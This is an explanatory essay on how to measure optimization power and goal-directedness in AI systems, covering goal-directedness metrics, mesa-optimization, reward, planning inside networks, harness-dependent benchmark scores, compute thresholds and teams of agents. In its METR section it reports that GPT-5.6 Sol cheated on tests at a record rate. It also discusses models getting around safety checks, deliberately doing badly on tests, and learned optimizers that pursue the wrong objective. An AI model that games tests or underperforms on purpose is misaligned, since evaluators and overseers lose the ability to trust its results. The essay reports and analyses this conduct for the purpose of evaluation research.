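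One of their theorems could help with monitoring AI systems. If a system can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it must score at least as high for goal-directedness toward tomorrow's outcomes as toward next week's. Investigators looking for long-term goals could therefore start with short-term effects, provided they know which effects to check. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a low score may mean only that nobody thought of the right variable. The calculation also requires running different behaviours in the system's environment, and it may be impractical for large problems.

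### Does the mouse want cheese?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no objective measure of this kind is possible. In their first example, a mouse looks for cheese that isn't there. It may behave exactly like a mouse wandering about, and with no cheese to find, every behaviour gets the same score. If we replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, random movement is again as good as any other strategy.

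These cases don't seem very damaging. Zero is a sensible score if the measure is about evidence, because a mouse in a grid without cheese gives no evidence that it wants cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that such problems would be easy to fix.

Their more serious objection is that it is unclear what counts as the goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, it might want to eat now or later, or it might only be trying to stave off hunger. Suppose that half the time the cheese is cheddar and the mouse always goes to it, and half the time it is brie and the mouse moves at random. The mouse's goal-directedness is about 0.19 bits if we say its goal is cheese, and 0.5 bits if we say its goal is cheddar. Here the measure can identify the better description, but only if we recorded the type of cheese. If we recorded only whether the mouse got any, we could not tell that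 it prefers cheddar.

Other agents make the problem harder. Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse to the grid, competing for the cheese. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a system's goal can be identified by looking inside it. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that systems don't store goals in a recognizable form, since different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. But this is a single experiment on very small networks, and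 they admit that the result could be due to the program they used.

They conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. MacDermott and colleagues largely agree, since they describe their measure as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. The two groups disagree about how much this matters. Investigators who agree on the variables can still compare scores, just as people who agree on a baseline can compare measurements in bits. But two teams that choose different variables may reach different conclusions about the same AI system, and the system's behaviour alone can't settle which team chose better.

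### Ability and willingness

A system can fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by using all of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

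Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average. The model could reach 17 cm if it measured as carefully as it can, but it reaches only 16 cm. It gained 1 cm over random out of a possible 2 cm, so it scores 0.5. A weaker model that could reach only 16 cm, and does, scores 1.

This measure requires a named goal, but it can give identical agents with different tasks the same score because it scores each agent relative to that agent's own limits. It is undefined for an impossible task, where the best possible result is no better than a random one, because the formula then divides by zero.

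Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025. The models worked with three to five simulated blocks, whose heights they could measure any number of times, but each measurement was off by about 10%. The four tasks were building a tall tower, planning two towers of nearly equal height, planning and building them with random interruptions, and doing all of this without being given the heights. The researchers estimated each model's abilities by testing it separately on every step, such as measuring a block or choosing the best arrangement. They used these results to simulate how well it would do on the whole task if it tried as hard as it had on the steps.

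Most models fell short of their simulated best, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a bigger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using all their abilities. The length of the text the models had to keep track of didn't explain the shortfall.

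The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar on two other tests, one of how many measurements a model took when estimating a height and one of how willing it was to rebuild a tower that kept falling down. Being good at the steps didn't guarantee a high score. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building the towers they were told to build, but no better than other models when they also had to plan them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap.

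This is reasonable evidence that willingness is a somewhat stable property of a model, but only in one simple simulated world and for models that have been replaced by newer ones. The researchers left out models trained to reason at length because they kept making up the simulation's replies. The method also assumes that short tasks require less willingness than long ones. If a model also makes too little effort on the separate steps, the method will underestimate its abilities and give it too high a score.

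*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also tries to separate ability from goals. It describes testing an agent's basic skills, then changing its environment to see whether it still pursues the goal, and finally checking whether its internal activity contains information about the goal. Changing the environment would also expose the machine with the stuck padlock setting.

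Everitt and colleagues measured only how well models pursued the goal in their instructions. Developers also train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, and a model that measures each block only once may be pursuing those goals too. If so, a low score would show that the model had several goals, not that it was a weak optimizer.

### Which goal did GPT-5.6 Sol pursue?

Evaluators of current models face the same problem when a model finds a way to pass a test without doing the task as intended. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. R&D World reports that METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated before. The result depends almost entirely on how to count those attempts:

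| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the test to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone in bare feet and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

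The top and bottom rows describe the same behaviour but differ by a factor of more than 20 because they assume different goals. Cheating is a failure if the goal is to do the task as METR intended, but it is a success, and may be the most efficient method, if the goal is to get a pass. More data of the same kind wouldn't settle which row to use, because the choice depends on what we want to know. For someone who wants to hire Sol for a week of honest work, the top row is the relevant one. Someone who worries that Sol will get around safety checks would learn more from the record of how it cheated than from any of the three numbers.

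## Is the optimizer the training run, the trained model or the system around it?

People who agree on the goal may still mean different things by "the optimizer". With the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, they could mean the training run, the trained network or the full engine. The training run adjusted the 109 million parameters of the engine's neural network, the numbers that determine how the network responds to a position. The trained network processes a position once and gives each legal move a probability. The full engine uses those probabilities to decide which continuations to explore, then plays the move it explored most.

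Suppose only one of 32 legal moves wins, the network alone would play it half the time, and the full engine always plays it. The engine's choice is worth 5 bits of optimization compared with random moves, but only 1 bit compared with the network playing alone. To score the training run, we would need to know what share of all possible settings of the 109 million parameters gives a network at least this good. Nobody can calculate that share, but it must be tiny, so the training run's score would be far higher than 5 bits.

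Language models have a similar structure. A training run produces the model, the model produces text, and a *harness* turns the text into actions. The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts and context management. When someone says that one AI system optimizes harder than another, they could be comparing the training runs, the models or the harnesses.

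### Base optimizers and learned optimizers

The usual vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019), which calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. By this definition, the person who designed a bottle cap was an optimizer, but the cap isn't, because it keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything.

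The learning algorithm that trains a model is the *base optimizer*, because it searches through possible parameter settings. Sometimes the model it produces also runs a search. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a *mesa-optimizer*, using a Greek-derived prefix meant as the opposite of "meta". A plainer name is *learned optimizer*.

The base optimizer and the learned optimizer can have different objectives. In one of the paper's examples, developers train an agent to reach the door in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. The agent might learn to look for doors or to look for red things, and both would earn a perfect training score. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent that learned to look for red things will search just as competently but go to the wrong place. The training run exerted the same number of bits toward "reach the door" whichever objective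 the agent learned.

Hubinger and colleagues also asked when training would produce a learned optimizer at all, and they used bits to answer. Suppose an environment contains N different situations, each of which requires its own way of acting. The training run can apply P bits of optimization in total. It can spend them on tuning the model's responses to each situation, or on building a model that can apply x bits by searching when it meets a situation. If building that ability takes f(x) bits of training, then

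optimization per situation = (P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Suppose each bit of search ability takes 50 bits of training to build. If there are only 10 situations, spending those 50 bits on tuning adds 5 bits to each, compared with 1 bit from search. With 1,000 situations, tuning adds only 0.05 bits to each, so search is a much better use of training. Varied environments should therefore favour learned optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this is why evolution gave plants simple fixed responses but gave some animals brains that can work out what to do in new situations.

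They call this a toy model, and it makes two large simplifications. It treats P as roughly proportional to the number of training steps, although bits measure results and steps measure effort. It also adds the model's own bits to the training run's bits, which only makes sense if both push toward the same objective. They don't in the maze with blue doors, where an agent that is better at searching for red things moves away from the door more reliably.

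Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer may also be too narrow. Because it depends on what happens inside a system, a machine that had memorized the best move for every chess position wouldn't count, even though it would beat everyone. They admit that their concern is optimization toward "some coherent but unsafe objective", and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. They also say that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists.

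One argument for the definition is that knowing whether a system searches helps us predict things we can't predict from its behaviour in familiar situations. If we add a new piece to the game, the memorizing machine has no answer, while a program that searches can use the piece as soon as it is given the rules. This resembles the distinction between amortized optimization, which reuses answers learned earlier, and direct optimization, which looks for an answer when asked.

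### Does a trained model pursue its reward?

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program gives a numerical reward for good behaviour. This does not necessarily make the trained system pursue reward, or make it pursue reward more effectively after a longer training run.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that training an agent with reward doesn't necessarily make it a reward optimizer. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, an agent that learned to eat pizza because doing so earned it reward is a reward optimizer only if it would rather get the reward without the pizza than the pizza without the reward. This definition is broader than the one Hubinger and colleagues use, because it doesn't require the agent to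 search or to represent reward explicitly.

Turner argues that when an action earns a high reward, the learning algorithm changes the network so that whatever computation led to the action becomes more likely to happen again. He compares this to chiselling. If the computation was "there is pizza, so go to it", the algorithm strengthens that computation, and nothing in the process requires the network to have any notion of reward. He therefore also rejects the idea that a reward function is a kind of utility function, since it serves to change the network, not to express how good an outcome is.

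Some of the dispute that followed was about the meaning of "the agent's optimization target". The phrase can refer to the target of the training algorithm, which searches for parameters that earn high reward, or of the trained model, which may or may not seek reward when it acts. Turner narrowed his claim in 2023, noting that the essay is about model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and don't learn to simulate the environment. Critics reply that this leaves out the systems people now worry about, and that language models which exploit faulty tests are plainly optimizing for reward.

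Cheating on tests is weaker evidence of a model's goals than the critics suggest. A model that cheats might be pursuing reward, pursuing a passing result, or following a habit of looking for shortcuts because they worked in training. Any of the three would produce the cheating that METR recorded in GPT-5.6 Sol. Turner's pizza test would separate them, because it makes the model choose between reward and the thing that usually brings reward. Until someone runs such a test on a model, we can't infer what it is trying to achieve from how much training it received.

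The separation between the training run and the model also depends on training ending. *Two notions of a goal* points out that after release, an agent with a training cut-off only optimizes its actions, whereas people keep learning from feedback while they act. If an AI system kept updating itself in use, the base optimizer would still be running.

### Evidence of planning inside networks

Hubinger and colleagues guessed in 2019 that an ordinary network trained to play chess well, with no built-in search program, would plausibly have to learn something like a search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for one in the chess engine Leela in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They switched off Leela's search program and studied only its network, which can still reach a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

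The researchers began with 900,000 chess puzzles that have a single winning move, and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a smaller version of it did not. Simple rules of thumb probably fail in these positions. They then used a technique called *activation patching*. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, and ran the network on both versions. They copied the network's internal activity for a single square from the changed position into its processing of the original one. If this made the network less confident in the winning move, that square must have held information the network was using.

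The important square was the one where the player's next move would land, after the opponent's reply. In one of the middle layers, patching it had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. Patching even the most important of the unrelated squares had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%. Jenner and colleagues also trained a *probe*, a simple program that reads information from a network's internal activity. It identified the square where that next move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random parameters.

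This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead on these puzzles, because interfering with the look-ahead changed the network's choice. But the researchers followed only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several. A system that follows one line may not be searching in the sense that the 2019 definition requires. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later reported that the same network considers several possible sequences and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks varies a lot between positions.

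The network may look ahead and still not act on what it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's chess network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, some intermediate layer would have chosen the right move but the final output was wrong. The network solved 23,601 puzzles selected by the same criteria.

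The look-ahead seems to have worked normally in these "forgotten" puzzles, since patching and probes gave results similar to those of Jenner and colleagues. In 97% of them, the part of the network that predicts the result of the game rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose. Most of the puzzles involved sacrificing a piece, and the network usually preferred a quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted its internal activity to weaken its late layers' preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The network can therefore work out better moves than it plays, so measuring only its internal search would overrate its play, while measuring only its play would underrate its search.

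Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found a fuller kind of planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Planning ahead is valuable because pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. The researchers had not given the network a simulator of the game or a search program. They trained probes to read, for each square, whether the player would step there again and from which direction, and whether a box would leave the square and in which direction. Together, these readings formed routes connecting boxes to targets. The network seemed to extend the routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and to revise those that would not work.

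To check that these were plans and not by-products, Bush and colleagues edited them. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short route or a long one. They then added the internal pattern for "never step here" to squares on the short route, along with a pattern pointing toward the long one. In the last of the network's three layers, these edits made the player complete the level by the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of similar size. Similar edits to a box's route in another 200 levels succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random patterns. Editing the box's route in the first layer was less effective, at 56.2% compared with 31.5%.

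When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the network got 15 extra rounds of internal computation, and the plans that the probes decoded became steadily more accurate. The network also solved more levels. It began to benefit from the extra steps at about the same point in training as it began to represent its plans clearly. After training had ended and the parameters were fixed, the same network optimized better when it had more time to compute.

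The evidence from language models is more mixed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts something as planning only if the model has an internal representation of a later word that both causes it to produce that word and shapes the words leading up to it. The paper's simplest test asks a model to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" instead of "a", the model must already anticipate "accountant".

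Among the Qwen-3 models, only the version with 14 billion parameters reliably used "an" correctly. Hanna and Ameisen found internal features that represented the coming word, and switching them off made the model less likely to write "an". Strengthening the features in smaller models that had failed made them more likely to use "an" correctly.

Rhyming couplets were harder. The largest models tested did choose a rhyme early. When the researchers replaced one rhyme's features with another's at the end of the first line, the second line ended in the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the rhyme suited the new ending no better than the original words had, so the models had done little to prepare for the rhyme they chose. Earlier research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Hanna and Ameisen describe, found more preparation. After a first line about grabbing a carrot, the model settled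 on "rabbit" and wrote a line about hunger that led up to it.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared 14 models from three families on the same kind of task. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. They then replaced the internal activity at the line break with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in up to 63% of completions (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%) in Gemma-3-27B, Google's 27-billion-parameter model. It had almost no effect in any other model, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Those models went back to the last word of the first line when they needed a rhyme, and did not use the information at the line break.

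Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts for the patching, so the 63% is rough, but the difference between Gemma and the others is too large to be a sampling accident. The difference undermines a simple link between a model's size and its planning, since a model more than twice as large as Gemma didn't do what Gemma did. It also shows that finding a plan-like signal inside a model doesn't establish that the model uses it.

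None of these experiments measures an amount of optimization. The results (seven moves ahead, 98.8% of levels and 63% of rhymes) come from different tests and have no common unit. The language models are also fairly small by current standards, and the tests cover only planning that the models don't write out. Models trained to reason can write long plans before they answer, which Hanna and Ameisen deliberately exclude. How much of that text is kept from one step of a task to the next depends on the harness.

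### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out what the goal is, and then reach it in few moves. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports what happened in September 2026, when the foundation that runs the benchmark tested one model in two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

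| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, Astra writes notes to itself and carries forward only the ones it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves Astra's private reasoning between requests and condenses conversations that grow too long, so that the model can keep using its earlier work. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens and was about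 3.7 times as fast with the adapter.

With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Changing the effort level made a large difference in the Standard harness but almost none with the adapter, partly because scores with the adapter were already near 100%. In the Standard harness, Astra did worse at low effort than with no reasoning. More effort usually means more optimization, but here it doesn't give a reliable ranking, even for one model and one goal.

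ARC Prize uses the two scores to measure different things. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal set-up, so Astra's 62.7% on it is the score to compare with those of other models. The adapter score measures how well Astra does with the tools its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, and doesn't take either as proof that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

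Many reports compared scores from different harnesses. They set the 99.9% that OpenAI announced for Astra against 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, and admits that the technology site had published the same comparison. With both models in the Standard harness, the gap is 55 points instead of 92. Sol also benefits from a better harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping Sol's reasoning and condensing its long conversations tripled its score.

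The right figure depends on the argument. To find out whether OpenAI's newer training run produced a better model, we should keep the harness fixed. To find out what Astra could do if someone set it a dangerous task, we should use the best harness that person is likely to have. That harness may not exist yet when the developer tests the model, and a score from a weaker one is a lower bound on the danger.

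ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go. Some of the search now took place outside the network, in ordinary software that the model had written. ARC Prize describes these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and doesn't try to divide the credit. Dividing it would be hard, because the model wrote the programs and might fail without them. The same difficulty arises on a larger scale when many agents work together.

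### What compute thresholds count

Laws that single out the most powerful AI models mostly use a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, applies to models above 10²⁶. Both totals include later stages of training such as fine-tuning. They exclude the computing a model uses after release and don't account for its harness, so Astra's training compute is the same whether it scores 62.7% or 99.9%.

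Training compute can also rank models in the wrong order when it is used to measure optimization power. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Yet GPT-5 was more capable, especially when it reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI had apparently found that extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model brought more improvement than making the model bigger. Epoch AI's estimate is uncertain because OpenAI doesn't publish its figures.

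Hubinger and colleagues observed in 2019 that developers spent vastly more computing on training a model than on running it, so they expected training to do most of the optimization. Models that reason at length move some of this work to the moment of use, where a threshold on training compute doesn't count it. This partly fits the trade-off Hubinger and colleagues described between optimizing during training and optimizing during use.

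A fixed threshold also goes out of date. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today could be matched in two years with about 1.1 × 10²⁴, well below the European threshold.

Regulators can use training compute as a measure before anything goes wrong. A developer has to plan and pay for a large training run in advance, so it knows roughly how many operations the run will take before there is a model to test. The unit is the same for every company, and regulators can check the figure against records of chips and cloud services, which are hard to hide at this scale. A thousandfold difference in compute usually comes with a large difference in what models can do, though a twofold difference may not. Because large runs are expensive, a high threshold does not affect most developers.

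These advantages are enough if the threshold is only used to choose which models to examine more closely. The AI Act uses it in roughly this way. A developer above the line can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the line based on other criteria, such as its capabilities or number of users. Judging those capabilities brings back all the problems with harnesses, goals and cheating, but training compute stays the same when a developer picks a different harness or a model deliberately does badly on a test.

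## Does optimization add up across agents and institutions?

A threshold on training compute applies to one model at a time, but a developer can set a thousand copies of that model to work on the same problem. Adding up what each copy can do alone may not tell us what they can do together. Bostrom assumes that efforts can be added this way in his equation for an intelligence explosion, which adds a machine's effort to the effort of the people improving it.

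### Two cooks

Suppose two cooks each have 1,024 recipes, try them all and keep the best. A random pick would do as well only once in 1,024 times, so each cook exerts 10 bits of optimization. Their joint total depends on how their work combines.

Suppose one cook makes soup, another makes cake, and the dinner is only as good as the worse dish. A dinner as good as theirs needs both the best soup and the best cake, so the cooks' bits add up to 20, just as the bits did for the robots that tidied two independent rooms.

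If both cooks make soup from separate sets of 1,024 recipes and serve the better one, the guests get the best of 2,048, which is worth 11 bits. The second cook has added only one bit. Each further doubling of the number of cooks adds one more bit, so reaching 20 bits on a single soup would take 1,024 cooks. If the two cooks have the same recipes, the second adds nothing.

Finally, suppose the two cooks share a pot and disagree about how hot the soup should be. Each adds between 1 and 1,024 drops of chilli sauce. One wants it as hot as possible and adds 1,024, while the other wants it mild and adds 1. The total is 1,025 drops, exactly the average for two random amounts. If each cook's utility rises or falls in proportion to the number of drops, both get the same utility they would expect from random amounts. Yudkowsky's formula gives each of them about 1 bit, but random amounts would average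 about 1.4 bits. If both had wanted it hot, they would together have exerted 20 bits.

For the bits to add up, the cooks need a shared goal, and their parts of the outcome have to be independent. If the same choice of butter decided both dishes, so that the butter for the best soup also made the best cake, one random pick would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting both right, and the dinner would be worth 10 bits. The goal also has to combine the parts suitably. If the guests will eat only the better of the two dishes, random picks do as well as the cooks whenever either dish is the best of its kind, which happens about twice in 1,024 times. The cooks have then exerted about 9 bits together, less than the 10 bits each exerted alone.

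Shannon wanted the information in two independent events to be the sum of the information in each. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, whose six requirements led back to expected utility, thought it natural to ask for a similar property in a measure of optimization. They had not worked out how to formulate it and recommended the problem to anyone continuing their work. The example of the cooks suggests why this is harder for optimization than for information. Adding up the optimization in two independent dishes requires a standard for a good dinner, whereas the total information in two independent messages doesn't depend on what anyone wants from them.

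Work done in sequence raises a similar problem with baselines. If one cook shortlists the best 32 of 1,024 recipes and another picks the best of the 32, each contributes 5 bits, for a total of 10. But this holds only if we compare the second cook's choice with a random pick from the shortlist. If we compare it with a random pick from all 1,024, she contributes 10 bits and the total is 15.

### Optimization over a distance

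An optimizer's actions usually have to pass through a series of stages before they affect its targets. Wentworth measured optimization by the KL divergence between the distribution of outcomes with the optimizer and the distribution in a reference case, such as one where its outputs are random. He proved that if each stage depends only on the one before, the number of bits of optimization can fall from one stage to the next but never rise.

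For example, a manager always sends the same order out of 1,024 possible ones, which is 10 bits of optimization compared with random orders. The factory makes only 256 products, and four orders lead to each, so the choice of product carries 8 bits. The shop ignores half of the deliveries and stocks a random product instead, so the distribution of products on its shelf differs by only about 3 bits from what random orders would produce.

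The proof calculates the joint KL divergence for two neighbouring stages, the manager's order and the factory's output, in two ways. Given the order, the factory behaves the same under both distributions, so the joint divergence equals the divergence for the order alone. The joint divergence also equals the divergence for the output plus a remainder that can't be negative. The divergence for the output therefore can't exceed the divergence for the order.

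The theorem assumes that only the optimizer differs between the two cases. The factory workers may be brilliant, but their responses to each order count as part of the world. Adding up an organization's optimization from the top down would therefore leave out everything the staff contribute.

One reader applied the theorem to an online game that accepts 10,000 on-or-off inputs a second. A player can send 36 million inputs in an hour, so anything the player can reliably bring about in that time must have a probability of at least 1 in 2^36,000,000 under random inputs. This bound is so loose that it rules out very little. Another reader pointed out that when a player leaves the keyboard, the game receives no inputs rather than random ones. If no input is the reference case, the divergence has no upper limit.

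A commenter described a case in which someone sends a few lines of code to a remote server, and the code grows into a superintelligence that remakes the world. The sender has exerted little optimization, because a random process would have a fair chance of producing so short a program. The reply was that the sender can't choose the superintelligence's goals this way, and that choosing them would take more bits. That seems right as a defence of the theorem, but, as with the coin-vaporizing AI, a low score doesn't limit the damage.

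### What one bit of observation can unlock

Wentworth's theorem doesn't cover an optimizer that can see something about the later stages before it acts. He took up that case separately, starting with a very small example that can be pictured as a lamp that lights only if a switch matches a hidden coin. Someone who can't see the coin lights the lamp half the time whatever they do, so they have no control over it. Seeing the coin lets them choose light or dark every time, so one bit of observation gives them one bit of optimization.

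He conjectured that it could never provide more than this. He made the question exact by imagining a system given a random goal and asking how much an observer could learn about that goal from the outcome alone. The observer would learn nothing if the system had no control over the outcome, and a lot if it had fine control.

The conjecture was false. Suppose a 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a million bits. Without the password, a system has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of guessing it, so it can expect to exert about a billionth of a bit of optimization. With the password, it can exert a million bits. Wentworth then guessed that each bit of observation can roughly double the bits of optimization, though this rule is incomplete because the lamp goes from zero bits to one. Others thought there might be no cap.

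A theorem from control theory, due to Touchette and Lloyd, seems to point the other way. It measures the range of outcomes by Shannon entropy and shows that each bit by which a policy narrows that range, beyond the best any blind policy could manage, requires at least one bit of information about the starting state. The two results are compatible because the theorem's baseline is the blind policy's best performance from any starting situation, including one where the password happens to be the one it always types.

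In the password example, the password and access to the channel can belong to different people. A spy who knows the password but has no access can do nothing with it, and an operator who has access but no password can do practically nothing. Together they exert a million bits of optimization power. A group's optimization power can therefore be far above the sum of its members', as well as below it.

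*A Mathematical Theory of Value* (Qian, 2026) models an agent as a gambler who keeps reinvesting its winnings, and measures success by how fast its resources grow. An observation can raise an agent's growth rate by no more than the information in that observation. Earlier versions of the preprint claimed that the sum of several agents' separate gains could not exceed the information they jointly had. A reviewer found a counterexample in which two agents both see everything and each reinvests its own budget. Each gets the full gain, so the sum is twice the supposed limit. Qian withdrew the claim, and the limit now applies only to agents that pool their budgets and knowledge, which effectively makes them one agent.

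### Whose optimization built the power plant?

A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's 2008 posts raised the problem of dividing credit. He observed that the same person could build very different cars if born in 1900 or today, because of what other people had discovered in between, and that on a desert island he himself could build a wooden bicycle at best. Yudkowsky agreed that a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as a crew, though much of the extra effort comes at the end. He said this was partly why he wrote "optimization processes" rather than "optimizer".

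The reader gave the example of two identical computers buried on the moon, both running software that could become a powerful AI. Only one has enough energy nearby to dig itself out, so their power over the future is very different. He asked how much of the universe we have to include in the process before its power has a single value. He also asked whether Yudkowsky would count as being as powerful as a friendly AI if he built one.

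A natural way to assign credit is to remove one contributor and see what is lost. A nuclear power plant needs engineers, the steel industry and nuclear physics, so each gets credit for the whole plant, and the credits add up to three plants. If two cooks know the same recipes, removing either one changes nothing, so each gets zero credit even though the kitchen as a whole scores 10 bits.

Game theory has a fix, the Shapley value, which averages a member's contribution over every order in which the members could have joined. The two cooks then get 5 bits each, and the spy and the operator get half a million each. These shares always sum to the total, but each one depends on who else is in the group. The spy's share could differ on the next job, so the shares don't help to predict what a new team will do.

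### Are corporations already superintelligent?

Some people argue that companies already optimize better than any individual human. A manufacturer can build an airliner, which no single person can do, by dividing the work into thousands of parts that must all be good. This is the soup-and-cake case on a large scale. Companies also outlive their staff and can pursue profit in ways that few of their employees would have chosen. If this is right, societies have centuries of experience living with superhuman optimizers and can regulate AI roughly as they regulate firms.

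The other side replies that dividing the work helps only with work that can be divided. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game against tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet, and he won. The voters played much better than most of them could have alone, but choosing a chess move is harder to divide among people than building an airliner. Many ordinary people can't match an exceptional one on a problem that needs a single idea none of them would have. Bostrom allows for a superintelligence made of many lesser minds, but his definition requires it to perform far beyond anything that exists now, which excludes today's companies.

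A company may also lack a consistent goal. Suppose three directors are choosing a site for a factory. One ranks Leeds above Lyon above Turin, the second ranks Lyon above Turin above Leeds, and the third ranks Turin above Leeds above Lyon. Two directors prefer Leeds to Lyon, two prefer Lyon to Turin, and two prefer Turin to Leeds. These majority preferences don't give the board a consistent ranking, even though each director has one, so the formula for bits doesn't apply to the board's decisions.

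The two sides are mostly talking about different tasks. A large company can get more things right at once than any person can. I. J. Good's machine, which designs better machines than any human could, would also need to be better than any person at single hard problems. Experience with companies is therefore a weak guide to that machine, but a better guide to large groups of AI agents that are each about as able as a person.

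### Teams of AI agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with teams on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The teams were organized in four ways. In *independent* teams, the agents worked alone and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. *Centralized* teams had one agent that assigned the work and checked it. *Decentralized* teams debated in rounds, and *hybrid* teams combined a leader with some direct discussion. This gave 260 combinations of model, task set and organization. The tools, prompts and total amount of reasoning were the same for teams and single agents.

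This last condition makes the comparison stricter than the one with the cooks, where the second cook brought another 1,024 recipes. If two cooks instead try 512 soups each, they end up with the best of 1,024, exactly what one cook gets alone. Counting bits predicts no gain from teams here, and a loss if talking uses up effort. The results varied enormously with the task:

| Task | Success rate of one agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
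|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
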